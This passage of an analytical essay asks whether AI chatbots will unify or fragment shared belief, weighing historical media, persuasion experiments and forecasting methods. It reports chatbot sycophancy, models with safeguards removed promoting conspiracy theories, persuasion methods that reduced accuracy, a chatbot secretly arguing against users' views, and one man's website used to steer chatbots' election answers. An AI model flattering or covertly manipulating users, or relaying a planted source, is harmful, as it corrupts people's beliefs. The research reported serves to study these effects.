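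The European Union's Digital Services Act does not make false statements illegal or appoint anyone to decide what is true. In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million, on X for selling the blue check marks that had once confirmed who an account belonged to, and for providing poor access to data about advertisements and posts. The Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier and had still not decided whether X was doing enough about illegal content and disinformation. In January 2026 it opened another investigation, into X's chatbot Grok. The act's effect on what Europeans believe is unknown.

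### Have the lags become shorter?

To compare these responses with the responses to print, we need similar starting points for each medium. Cheap American daily newspapers began in 1833, and by 1870 the large cities had about one copy for every five residents, or roughly one per household. Regular radio broadcasting began in 1920, and just over half of American households had a set by 1931. The web opened in 1991, and about half of American adults were online by 2000. Social media started in 2004, and about half of American adults used it by 2011.

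| Response | Year | Years from the technology's start | Years from wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most big-city dailies independent | 1920 | 87 | 50 |
| *Canons of Journalism* | 1922 | 89 | 52 |
| Radio Act | 1927 | 7 | −4 |
| Fairness doctrine | 1949 | 29 | 18 |
| Wikipedia's sourcing rule | 2003 | 12 | 3 |
| Facebook's fact-checkers | 2016 | 12 | 5 |
| Community Notes across the US | 2022 | 18 | 11 |
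| Digital Services Act in full | 2024 | 20 | 13 |

These lags are far shorter than most of those for print, and the Radio Act even came before most homes had a radio. But part of the difference comes from when we measure. Social media is only 22 years old, so no lag for it can be longer than that. An observer in 1485, 35 years after Gutenberg set up his press, could have listed the Venetian printing monopoly of 1469 and the new censorship in Mainz, and concluded that institutions adapt to print in an average of 27 years. The list could not have included the Peace of Westphalia or the Statute of Anne, which came later.

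Some of the shortening is probably real. Governments in 1927 already had experience licensing wireless telegraphs, and Wikipedia could rely on journalism and scientific publishing, which had taken centuries to develop. New technologies also spread faster, so their problems become urgent sooner.

However, the table mostly dates rules, which can take effect long before people agree on anything. The Radio Act let listeners hear stations clearly but did not make them believe the same things. For newspapers, we can measure something closer to agreement: whether Republican and Democratic papers gave the two parties the same coverage. If adaptation was complete only when they did, it took more than a century from 1870, about as long as many of the responses to print. No comparable measure exists for the online institutions, and the experience of Facebook's fact-checkers suggests that a system can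 lose one side's trust while it is still improving accuracy.

Institutions can also abandon their adaptations. The fairness doctrine lasted 38 years and Facebook's American fact-checking program about eight. Both had some effect, but each lost the conditions that had supported it. The case for the doctrine rested on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and cable made channels plentiful. The doctrine would probably not have covered Fox News, because the channel reached viewers by cable and needed no broadcast frequency.

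Independent newspapers have also lost much of their economic support. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell by more than four-fifths between 2005 and 2020 as advertisers moved online. Gentzkow and colleagues' reasoning implies that when profits per reader are smaller, owners should lose less money by slanting coverage toward their own politics. Hirano and Snyder found no sign of this through 2018, when the partisan gap in coverage was still close to zero, although their sample shrinks after 1980 and includes only papers that survived. Even-handed coverage seems to have outlasted the business conditions that encouraged it, but it now reaches far fewer readers.

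## What is known so far about chatbots and shared belief

Chatbots spread much faster than radio did. Half of American adults had used one within four years of ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI now reports over 1.2 billion weekly users. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, cites a Pew survey in which 42 percent of American adults used chatbots to search for information, more than for any other purpose.

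The effect of all this use on shared belief depends on how similar the chatbots' answers are, how much a conversation changes someone's mind, and how often people have such conversations. Researchers have good evidence about single conversations, some about the answers, and very little about whole populations.

### The argument that chatbots bring beliefs together

Dan Williams, who thinks social media mostly revealed opinions that people already held, expects chatbots to return influence to experts. In a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, he calls them a "technocratising force". He argues that human experts often come across as condescending, whereas a chatbot is polite and can respond to each person's doubts, which no newspaper or broadcaster could do. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he describes the thesis as "highly speculative" and says he bases it mainly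 on his own use of chatbots.

He also expects commercial pressure to keep the answers accurate. He argues, as quoted in Roper (2026), *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, that AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence, and that partisan or false answers would make their product less useful and expose them to lawsuits. Kotran adds that the companies' most important customers are businesses, such as law firms and banks, which need correct answers.

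The Argument puts more weight on how few companies can afford to train a leading model. Those companies hire from the same few thousand researchers and train on much of the same text, which heavily overrepresents newspapers and academic publishers. They then train their models further to give answers in line with mainstream expert opinion. Users can still ask for the best case for any position, but the essay compares this to the variety of books from a printing trade with gatekeepers.

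Chatbots often give similar answers to questions that divide their users. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many conservative readers. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. The journalist Kelsey Piper put the same 15 questions to American and Chinese chatbots and found that their answers expressed liberal, secular values even in languages whose speakers mostly don't share them.

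### Burn-Murdoch's test

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, tried to estimate how such answers would affect public opinion. He published the results on March 28, 2026, using opinions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He did not recruit human users. As a critique in UnHerd explains, he had language models play the users, gave half of them political views taken from the survey, and had them discuss policy with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average:

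new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

He found that every chatbot moved people away from the extremes. Grok's answers pulled toward the center-right, while answers from GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled toward the center-left.

We can apply his formula to the three people at 2, 5 and 8 to see how much of this result comes from the method:

| Chatbot's answers | Views afterwards | Variance |
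|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 5, 8 | 6 |
| 5 for everyone | 2.6, 5, 7.4 | 3.8 |
| 9 for everyone | 3.4, 5.8, 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Halfway between 5 and the user's view | 2.3, 5, 7.7 | 4.9 |
| The user's own view | 2, 5, 8 | 6 |
| A more extreme version of it (1, 5, 9) | 1.8, 5, 8.2 | 6.8 |

As with a single television station, giving everyone the same answer reduces disagreement by the same amount whatever the answer is. The test can't show that real people would move closer together, because Burn-Murdoch assumed that each user would move a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's answer. He cited a study in *Science* to support this figure, but UnHerd points out that the study tested chatbots instructed to persuade people and did not find a constant shift of 20 percent.

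The test can show whether chatbots give different users similar answers, but a language model playing a voter may not argue or invite flattery as a human would. The political labels are also doubtful. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that the survey questions exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, so the far left of the scale was essentially Barack Obama's position.

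Another of his findings is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the formula. Chatbots almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

### Chatbots for different political sides

Elon Musk's company xAI has tried to make Grok less liberal. In 2025 it instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI had to withdraw many of the changes. The Argument treats this as a sign that owners will struggle to overcome the influence of the training text. But it also cites a *New York Times* analysis that found Grok's answers had moved right on government and the economy, though not on social questions. That analysis and Burn-Murdoch's results suggest that an owner can change a chatbot's politics to some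 extent.

Moderate differences between chatbots could separate groups while reducing disagreement overall. Suppose two groups each have members at 2, 5 and 8, and Burn-Murdoch's formula is correct. One group uses only a chatbot whose answers are at 3, and the other uses only a chatbot whose answers are at 7. After one conversation, the variance within each group falls from 6 to 3.8, while the groups' averages move from 5 to 4.6 and 5.4. After many conversations, the members of each group agree almost completely, with the first group near 3 and the second near 7. The outcome depends on whether people choose chatbots by their politics, as many cable news viewers chose channels.

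### Narrow answers and false consensus

Chatbots also give people a narrower range of information than a basic web search, according to University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). Answers have become more varied over the past three years, but ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports that even the most varied of 27 systems was nearly 19 percent below web search. This comparison may overstate how much each person misses, since someone who searches the web might open only one link. But different people open different links, so they would still have more in common if they all got similar answers from chatbots instead.

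The views chatbots share may be wrong or poorly supported. A chatbot trained on the astronomy textbooks of 1600 would have repeated the expert consensus that the Earth stands still. Dan Williams accepts that experts are sometimes mistaken and that a loss of variety could be dangerous. Today's chatbots also seem to favor the status quo. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that six chatbots supported a policy about 70 percent of the time when the question presented it as existing, but only about 34 percent when the same trade-off appeared as a new proposal. If that holds across countries, chatbots could strengthen agreement within each country on its own laws while doing little to bring countries together.

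Chatbots can also agree because they rely on a single source that their users don't know about. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a website designed to influence chatbots' answers about the election. In *Washington Post* tests quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026), ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. Claude relied on nonprofit voter guides in the first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. A voter who checked one chatbot against another could have mistaken one man's website for independent confirmation. Citing the site does not prove that an answer was false, but it shows how easily one person can reach users through several companies' products at once.

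### Flattery and advertising

The convergence argument depends on users with different opinions getting roughly the same answer. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, makes this less likely. Matthews considers it the main reason to doubt his own forecast, though he suspects serious cases affect a minority of users after very long conversations. Dan Williams expects chatbots to remain more reliable than most of the alternatives even if they flatter users somewhat.

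In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported on experiments with more than 3,000 people that tested how chatbots affect political opinions. A short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. But participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and thought it was unbiased, while they considered the challenging one highly biased.

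That preference is a problem for the idea that competition will keep chatbots accurate. Brady and Finkel argue in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse* that advertising will increase the pressure to flatter. OpenAI began showing advertisements to free users of ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks was earning over $100 million a year from them on an annualized basis. OpenAI says the advertisements do not influence the answers. Brady and Finkel reply that nobody at Facebook set out to polarize users either. Facebook wanted people to spend more time on the site, and divisive posts kept them there.

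Both sides may be right about different customers. A law firm loses money if a chatbot agrees with its mistakes, so it has good reason to pay for accuracy. Someone who discusses politics with a free chatbot rarely suffers for being wrong. Brady and Finkel base their forecast on an analogy with social media, and they do not show that ChatGPT's answers became more flattering after the advertisements began.

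### What a single conversation can change

The best-known evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs comes from an experiment that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A GPT-4 Turbo chatbot then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. On average, belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

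Later trials have mostly supported this result. Across nine trials, such dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to a review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the dialogues also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human, so the arguments seem to persuade people without relying on any special trust in machines.

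But chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In later experiments, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for theories that participants were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model increased belief about as much as it reduced belief when instructed to argue against the theories. Requiring it to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote them.

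*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on a much larger scale. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and the model tried to persuade them of an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and conversations with the best models shifted opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

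They compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Training open models' answers for persuasion, using a second model to choose the best reply | 2.3 points |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 points |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | 0.4 points |

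The small effect of personal information is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a chatbot does not need a different argument for every user. But the training method made a small open model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Many people outside the few companies that can build a leading model could therefore build a persuasive one.

The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to concentrate on information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, probably because a model can run out of well-supported facts for its side and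 then produce weaker ones. AEI notes that making many claims was persuasive whether or not they were true.

A study in *Nature* by Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues (2025) found similar effects on voters. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims.

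People also use chatbots to learn about politics, without anyone telling the chatbot to take a side. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 election. About a third of those who used chatbots had used one to research politics or current affairs. In the accompanying experiments, chatbots increased political knowledge about as much as web searches did. This is encouraging about accuracy, but gives little support to the idea that chatbots will create a common set of facts that search engines could not.

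Conversations with chatbots can also change how people feel about political opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) includes a study in which Democrats spent five minutes learning about environmental policy from a chatbot that played a typical Republican. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) tested written arguments with GPT-5.1 and found that their effect on attitudes toward the other party depended on how the dialogue was designed.

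### Grok as a fact-checker

On X, people consult a chatbot in public, in the middle of an argument. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and Rand studied nearly 1.7 million fact-check requests that users sent to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up about 8 percent of all requests to the two chatbots.

The chatbots agreed with each other about half the time and strongly disagreed on about one post in seven. In a sample of 100 posts, each chatbot matched professional fact-checkers' ratings a little over half the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64 percent of the time. The chatbots were not far behind the fact-checkers on these posts, but both rates are low for something meant to settle arguments. Matthews's example of a widely seen video may be easier to check than most claims people ask about.

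The researchers also showed fact-checks to about 1,600 Americans. The checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. Republicans also made a larger share of the requests to Grok than of those to Perplexity. A chatbot can therefore acquire a political reputation even when its answers often displease its owner's supporters. It may then face the same distrust as Facebook's fact-checkers.

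### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In almost all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a particular conversation. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to groups for another eight weeks.

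For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some people in those other groups had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
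|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Approximate 95 percent range | 0 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

One reason for the small effect is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers had chosen the subject because it relates to jobs, money and AI, but after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. They then added economic news and suggested questions to the service, and by the end 60 percent had encountered it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

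The rarity of the hidden arguments only partly explains their small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the arguments because of the experiment, attitudes shifted by only 0.07 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to make the arguments received over twice as many as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open discussion. In another test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favorably. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

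Users in the hidden persuasion group were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues interpret this as a commercial cost of manipulation, which fits Dan Williams's view that chatbots that give slanted answers do worse in the market. But the chatbot always argued against the user's opinion, so people may have disliked the disagreement more than the bias. That would fit Brady and Finkel's argument that companies have a reason to make chatbots flatter users. An experiment in which the chatbot secretly argued for what users already believed could help separate the two explanations.

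The study makes it less likely that a company could quietly change public opinion on one issue through brief mentions. It is weaker evidence about convergence, because the comparison group was using a chatbot too. If ordinary chatbots were drawing everyone's beliefs together, both groups would have changed and the experiment would have found no difference. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar non-users over a much longer period. Like the social media experiments, such a comparison would still miss any influence chatbots have on non-users through journalists, teachers and friends.

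How often people discuss politics with chatbots gives some idea of the direct effect. In late September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce their existing habits. But shared belief also includes beliefs about medicine, history and science, where people may have weaker opinions to defend.

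### More similar writing

Chatbots may affect what people write more than how they vote. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) collect estimates of how much published text people now produce with AI. Writers used language models on at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By late that year, AI-assisted writing made up about 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 percent in corporate ones.

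In experiments, help from AI makes different people's work more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, so each writer had a reason to accept the ideas. But the stories also resembled one another more. Other researchers found that people who used ChatGPT came up with more similar ideas, and that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles.

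Two people can use the same phrases to argue for opposite policies, so similar writing does not always mean similar beliefs. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring belief in an experiment where people wrote about a disputed question with a model configured to favor one side. The model changed both the arguments they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

Most of this evidence comes from single sessions. If the same effects accumulate across a society, they could reduce disagreement both within and between cultures and make mistakes harder to discover. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite work in philosophy showing that a research community does better when its members hold different views for a while, because this stops them from settling on a wrong answer too soon.

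### Could AI erode the knowledge it draws on?

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar proposed a different danger in a 2026 working paper. Their model separates general knowledge, such as the principles of medicine, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a hard diagnosis learns about the patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. If AI supplies the diagnosis, the patient benefits but the doctor may learn nothing to pass on.

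Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, explain the model with a simplified equation:

next year's general knowledge = (1 − share lost) × this year's general knowledge + contribution rate × human effort

Suppose a profession loses 10 percent of its general knowledge each year and adds an amount equal to its effort times a contribution rate of 0.1. If effort is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, knowledge stays at 0.8, because the 0.08 lost each year equals the 0.08 added. If AI leads people to halve their effort, knowledge falls slowly, to 0.54 after ten years and eventually to 0.4. If professional standards keep effort at 0.76, knowledge falls only to 0.76.

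In the full model, the decline can reinforce itself. People with less general knowledge gain less from studying a case, so they make even less effort, and the AI's advice gets worse because it draws on the same knowledge. Beyond some point, more accurate AI can therefore leave society worse off. This happens only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves, and the economists did not estimate how much people cut it.

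The model is about how much a society knows, not how much its members agree. But two doctors who disagree about a patient also rely on general knowledge to settle the question, so losing it would weaken a source they both accept.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites that ChatGPT had affected less. More programmers seem to have asked a chatbot in private instead, where nobody else could read or correct the answer. Kallel and El Louadi point out that some of the discussion may have moved to places that researchers can't see, such as companies' internal sites.

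They also object that the model divides knowledge too neatly into two fixed kinds and assumes that AI never adds to general knowledge, which is false wherever AI systems produce and publish new findings. They think governments are unlikely to adopt the model's suggested remedy of keeping AI less accurate than it could be. Finally, they note that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies, as Adrien Baillet did about the growing number of books. This objection is weak on its own, because earlier false alarms don't show that this one is false.

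Kallel and El Louadi's most useful objection is that people may spend the effort they save on something else. If programmers stop answering easy questions and publish solutions to harder ones, general knowledge could grow. Studies of customer support and professional writing show that AI makes people faster, but they do not measure whether people use the time they save for work others can learn from.

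## Using the historical cases to forecast AI's effects

Chatbots are too new to have a long record that would show whether they divide people. A forecaster can instead start from a base rate, which is how often earlier communication technologies divided the people who used them. To estimate it, the forecaster chooses an outcome to look for, collects comparable past cases (the reference class), decides whether the outcome occurred in each, and counts.

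The choice of reference class can reverse the answer. A comment on the LessWrong post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* gives the example of a bear, which is both a land mammal and a carnivorous predator. Most land mammals are not dangerous, but most carnivorous predators are. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem remains even if probability is treated as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can check which way of grouping them best predicts their claims. Someone forecasting AI's effect on shared belief has only one outcome to predict, and cannot check the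 forecast until it has happened.

### Six technologies and Laplace's rule

Suppose a technology counts as fragmenting if rival groups moved further apart during its first fifty years of wide use, or up to today if it is newer than that. The evidence in earlier sections suggests this coding:

| Technology | Coding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Printing in Europe | Fragmenting | Catholic and Protestant cities had separated by 1550 |
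| American newspapers | Not fragmenting | Republican and Democratic papers' coverage grew more alike |
| American network radio | Not fragmenting | Representatives moved closer together where exposure grew |
| American network television | Not fragmenting | Representatives moved closer together where it arrived early |
| American cable news | Fragmenting | Viewers moved toward the politics of their channel |
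| Internet and social media | Fragmenting (disputed) | People paid to leave Facebook became less divided on policy |

Three of the six are fragmenting. To turn a small count like this into a probability, forecasters often use a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century:

chance that it happens next time = (times it happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

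The rule assumes that before we look at any cases, every underlying rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary case of each outcome. This keeps a forecaster who has seen two harmless technologies from concluding that the third can't do harm.

Here the rule gives (3 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or 50 percent, with a 95 percent interval for the underlying rate of 18 to 82 percent. With no cases at all, it would also have given 50 percent, with an interval of 2.5 to 97.5 percent. The six technologies, which span more than five centuries, therefore narrow the range somewhat but don't change the estimate.

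The starting assumption also matters when there are so few cases. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson applied Laplace's rule to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can) and found "severe problems" with the result. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the method treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson replaced Laplace's starting assumption with ones based on common sense and several reference classes. Similarly, someone who thinks new media rarely divide people might start with one imaginary case that fragmented shared belief and nine that did not, which gives (3 + 1) ÷ (6 + 10), or 25 percent.

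### How the answer moves

The choice of a fifty-year window affects which technologies count as fragmenting. A twenty-year window for printing would end in 1520, before any city had formally adopted Luther's reforms, so printing would no longer count. A hundred-year window would add radio, because counties with more talk radio diverged from the others after 1987.

The number of technologies that count as fragmenting also depends on the scale of the groups compared. The table compares churches and political parties. If we compare countries and language groups instead, printing and newspapers both count as fragmenting, since they helped to break up the Latin-reading public and form national ones. Cable news and the internet have no clear effect of this kind. Radio and television mostly had national audiences, and a researcher could reasonably code them either way. If we compare neighbors in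 the same town, television becomes fragmenting because it reduced split-ticket voting. Printing probably drops out, if Eisenstein is right that it made the members of each group more alike, and the count would again be three of six, with television replacing printing.

Whether a medium fragmented shared belief depended most on who controlled it. The two network technologies had a few central producers, and neither fragmented belief. In the other four cases, audiences chose among rival producers, and three of those technologies fragmented belief.

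| Choice of cases | Fragmenting | Laplace's rule | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coding | 3 of 6 | 50% | 18 to 82% |
| Internet coded as not fragmenting | 2 of 6 | 38% | 10 to 71% |
| Twenty-year window | 2 of 6 | 38% | 10 to 71% |
| Hundred-year window | 4 of 6 | 63% | 29 to 90% |
| Only media with a few central producers | 0 of 2 | 25% | 1 to 71% |
| Only media with many rival producers | 3 of 4 | 67% | 28 to 95% |
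| China, Korea and Japan added as separate cases of printing | 3 of 9 | 36% | 12 to 65% |

Someone who thinks a few companies will control what chatbots say can therefore start from 25 percent, while someone who expects people to pick chatbots by their politics can start from 67 percent. These two people already disagreed about AI before looking at the historical cases, and counting the cases only expresses that disagreement in percentages.

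The list of possible outcomes affects the result. If we allow three outcomes (more division, less division and little change) instead of two, Laplace's rule divides by the number of cases plus three, which lowers the estimated chance of fragmentation from 50 to 44 percent without any new evidence. Coding each case as yes or no also gives the division of Western Christendom the same weight as a shift of a few percentage points in a presidential vote.

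### Related cases and missing ones

The intervals treat the six cases as independent, but two pairs are related. NBC and CBS ran both radio and television networks, under the same regulator and for much the same audience. Cable news and the internet spread through the United States in overlapping decades, while its politicians were already growing more polarized. If we count each pair as one case, two of the four cases are fragmenting. The estimate is still 50 percent, but the interval widens to 15–85 percent.

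The list also leaves out technologies that changed little. Historians write about printing because so much happened after it, but few have asked whether newsreels, the telephone, the photocopier, the fax machine, teletext or CB radio divided people. If all six belong on the list and none divided people, the count becomes three of twelve and the estimate falls to 29 percent. A forecaster can fairly exclude technologies that few people ever used, such as CB radio, because chatbots are already more widely used than that, but the telephone would stay on the list.

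Kallel and El Louadi instead use past alarms as their reference class, beginning with Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will make people forgetful. They argue that a long run of false alarms should make us think a new alarm is less likely to be right. They add that AI could break the pattern because earlier tools stored or transmitted the results of reasoning, whereas AI can do the reasoning.

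Their list can also be criticized for missing cases, because it includes only alarms that turned out to be false. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) quotes a sixteenth-century vicar of Croydon who warned, "We must root out printing or printing will root us out." The vicar was nearly right from an English Catholic priest's point of view. England's official church was permanently Protestant from 1559, although the Crown did more than the printers to bring that about.

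### Comparing features

One test of whether earlier communication technologies are a good reference class for AI is whether AI differs from them more than they differ from one another. If it does, we are reasoning by analogy, and giving a percentage makes the forecast look more exact than it is. We can instead ask which features of each technology affected shared belief, and which of those features AI shares.

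| Feature | Printing in 16th-century Germany | American network television | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | A workshop and type | A station and a license | Almost nothing | Very high for a leading model, low for a small one |
| Producers | Private shops in many towns | Three networks | Anyone with an account | A few large companies and many small ones |
| Control | Princes and city councils | Owners under a federal regulator | Companies that rank posts | Companies that train models |
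| Personalization | None | None | Each user gets a different selection | Each user gets a different text |
| Time to wide use | About 50 years | About 15 years | 7 years | Under 4 years |
| Who composes the text | Authors | Journalists | Users | The chatbot |

Leading chatbots look most like network television in their small number of producers, and network television drew people together. German radio is a reason for caution, because its effect on the Nazi vote reversed when control of the government changed. Chatbots also appear to personalize content as much as social media does, or more.

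The cost of entry could still change. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi point out that the economics of AI will be less centralized if small, cheap models can do much of the work of large ones. Chatbots would then be less like television and more like the press. Fast adoption probably affects when AI's effects arrive more than what they are.

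The chatbot's entry in the last row is unlike any other column's. Printers, broadcasters and social media companies distributed statements that somebody had made, so two people who disagreed about a pamphlet could compare their copies. A chatbot may write an answer that only one person ever sees, so users can't easily find out what it has told others. The closest precedent may be a profession such as the priesthood. A sixteenth-century bishop could issue a single catechism, but hundreds of priests then explained it in their own words to parishioners with different questions. How far their parishes agreed presumably depended on how the priests were trained and supervised, and how far chatbot users agree may depend on how chatbots are trained and supervised.

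Comparing features doesn't produce a probability, because nobody knows how much weight each feature deserves. It is also prone to hindsight bias, since we noticed these features after learning how the old cases turned out. But it helps a forecaster decide what to watch. If surveys show that Republicans and Democrats are settling on different chatbots, the forecaster should consider division more likely. A forecaster using Laplace's rule can't take that information into account without changing the reference class.

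### Site, logic and mechanism

In *AI is (not) the new* (2026), Google researchers Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton propose a more systematic way to compare features. They object to "gestalt analogies", their term for comparisons between whole technologies. For example, the claim that AI is the new printing press could be about the number of copies, the threat to established authorities or the speed of change, and each version suggests a different policy.

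The Brookings essay illustrates the problem. It argues that presses spread quickly because Gutenberg's design was, in today's terms, open-source, and it compares them to the thousands of open-source AI models. Since nobody could control the press itself, Pope Leo X tried in 1515 to control what it produced by forbidding books the Church had not approved. The essay concludes that governments should likewise supervise AI's effects rather than the technology. That may be good advice, but this part of the analogy doesn't support it, because Gutenberg's method was nearly secret for decades.

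Qadri and colleagues ask three questions about any comparison:

- **Site:** At what point in people's handling of knowledge does the technology act? The telegraph, for example, changed news reporting in one way and commodity trading in another.
- **Logic:** On what principle does it organize knowledge there?
- **Mechanism:** What physical or computational process puts that principle into practice? A card catalog and a search engine both point people to sources, but by different means.

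They apply these questions to two uses of large language models, finding information and summarizing it. An index points to a source, while a language model infers a probable answer from patterns in its training text. An encyclopedia offers the judgment of named editors whom readers can challenge, while a model's summary reflects what was common in the training text, as adjusted by later training.

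The framework then separates structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on choices that are still open. Qadri and colleagues consider it structural that chatbots make the origin of a claim harder to trace. An index shows its reader that one sentence comes from Jane Austen and another from a Reddit post, but a model can express both in the same smooth prose. Models also hide disagreement. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, but a user who sees one answer doesn't learn which views were dominant in the training text and which were marginal. A view could therefore seem widely agreed on even though nobody reached that agreement by argument.

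If these consequences are structural, adding links to the answers won't remove them. Qadri and colleagues say that letting a model search for documents before it answers only partly prevents the loss of origins, because the user still reads the model's version instead of the source. They suggest restricting some systems to querying and summarizing fixed databases that outsiders can audit.

Qadri and colleagues may underrate the links chatbots give to their sources. Reporters were able to measure how much chatbots relied on the Ballot Brief, one man's election website, because the chatbots cited it. Users can also ask a chatbot to set out the opposing views. Most probably won't, but that habit can change without a new mechanism. Qadri and colleagues concede that people can dispute where to draw the line between what the technology requires and what companies choose. The opacity of AI, for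 example, might be a necessary result of training on so much text, or it might result from companies' decisions not to publish training data or invest more in understanding their models.

### Was the division of the Church contingent?

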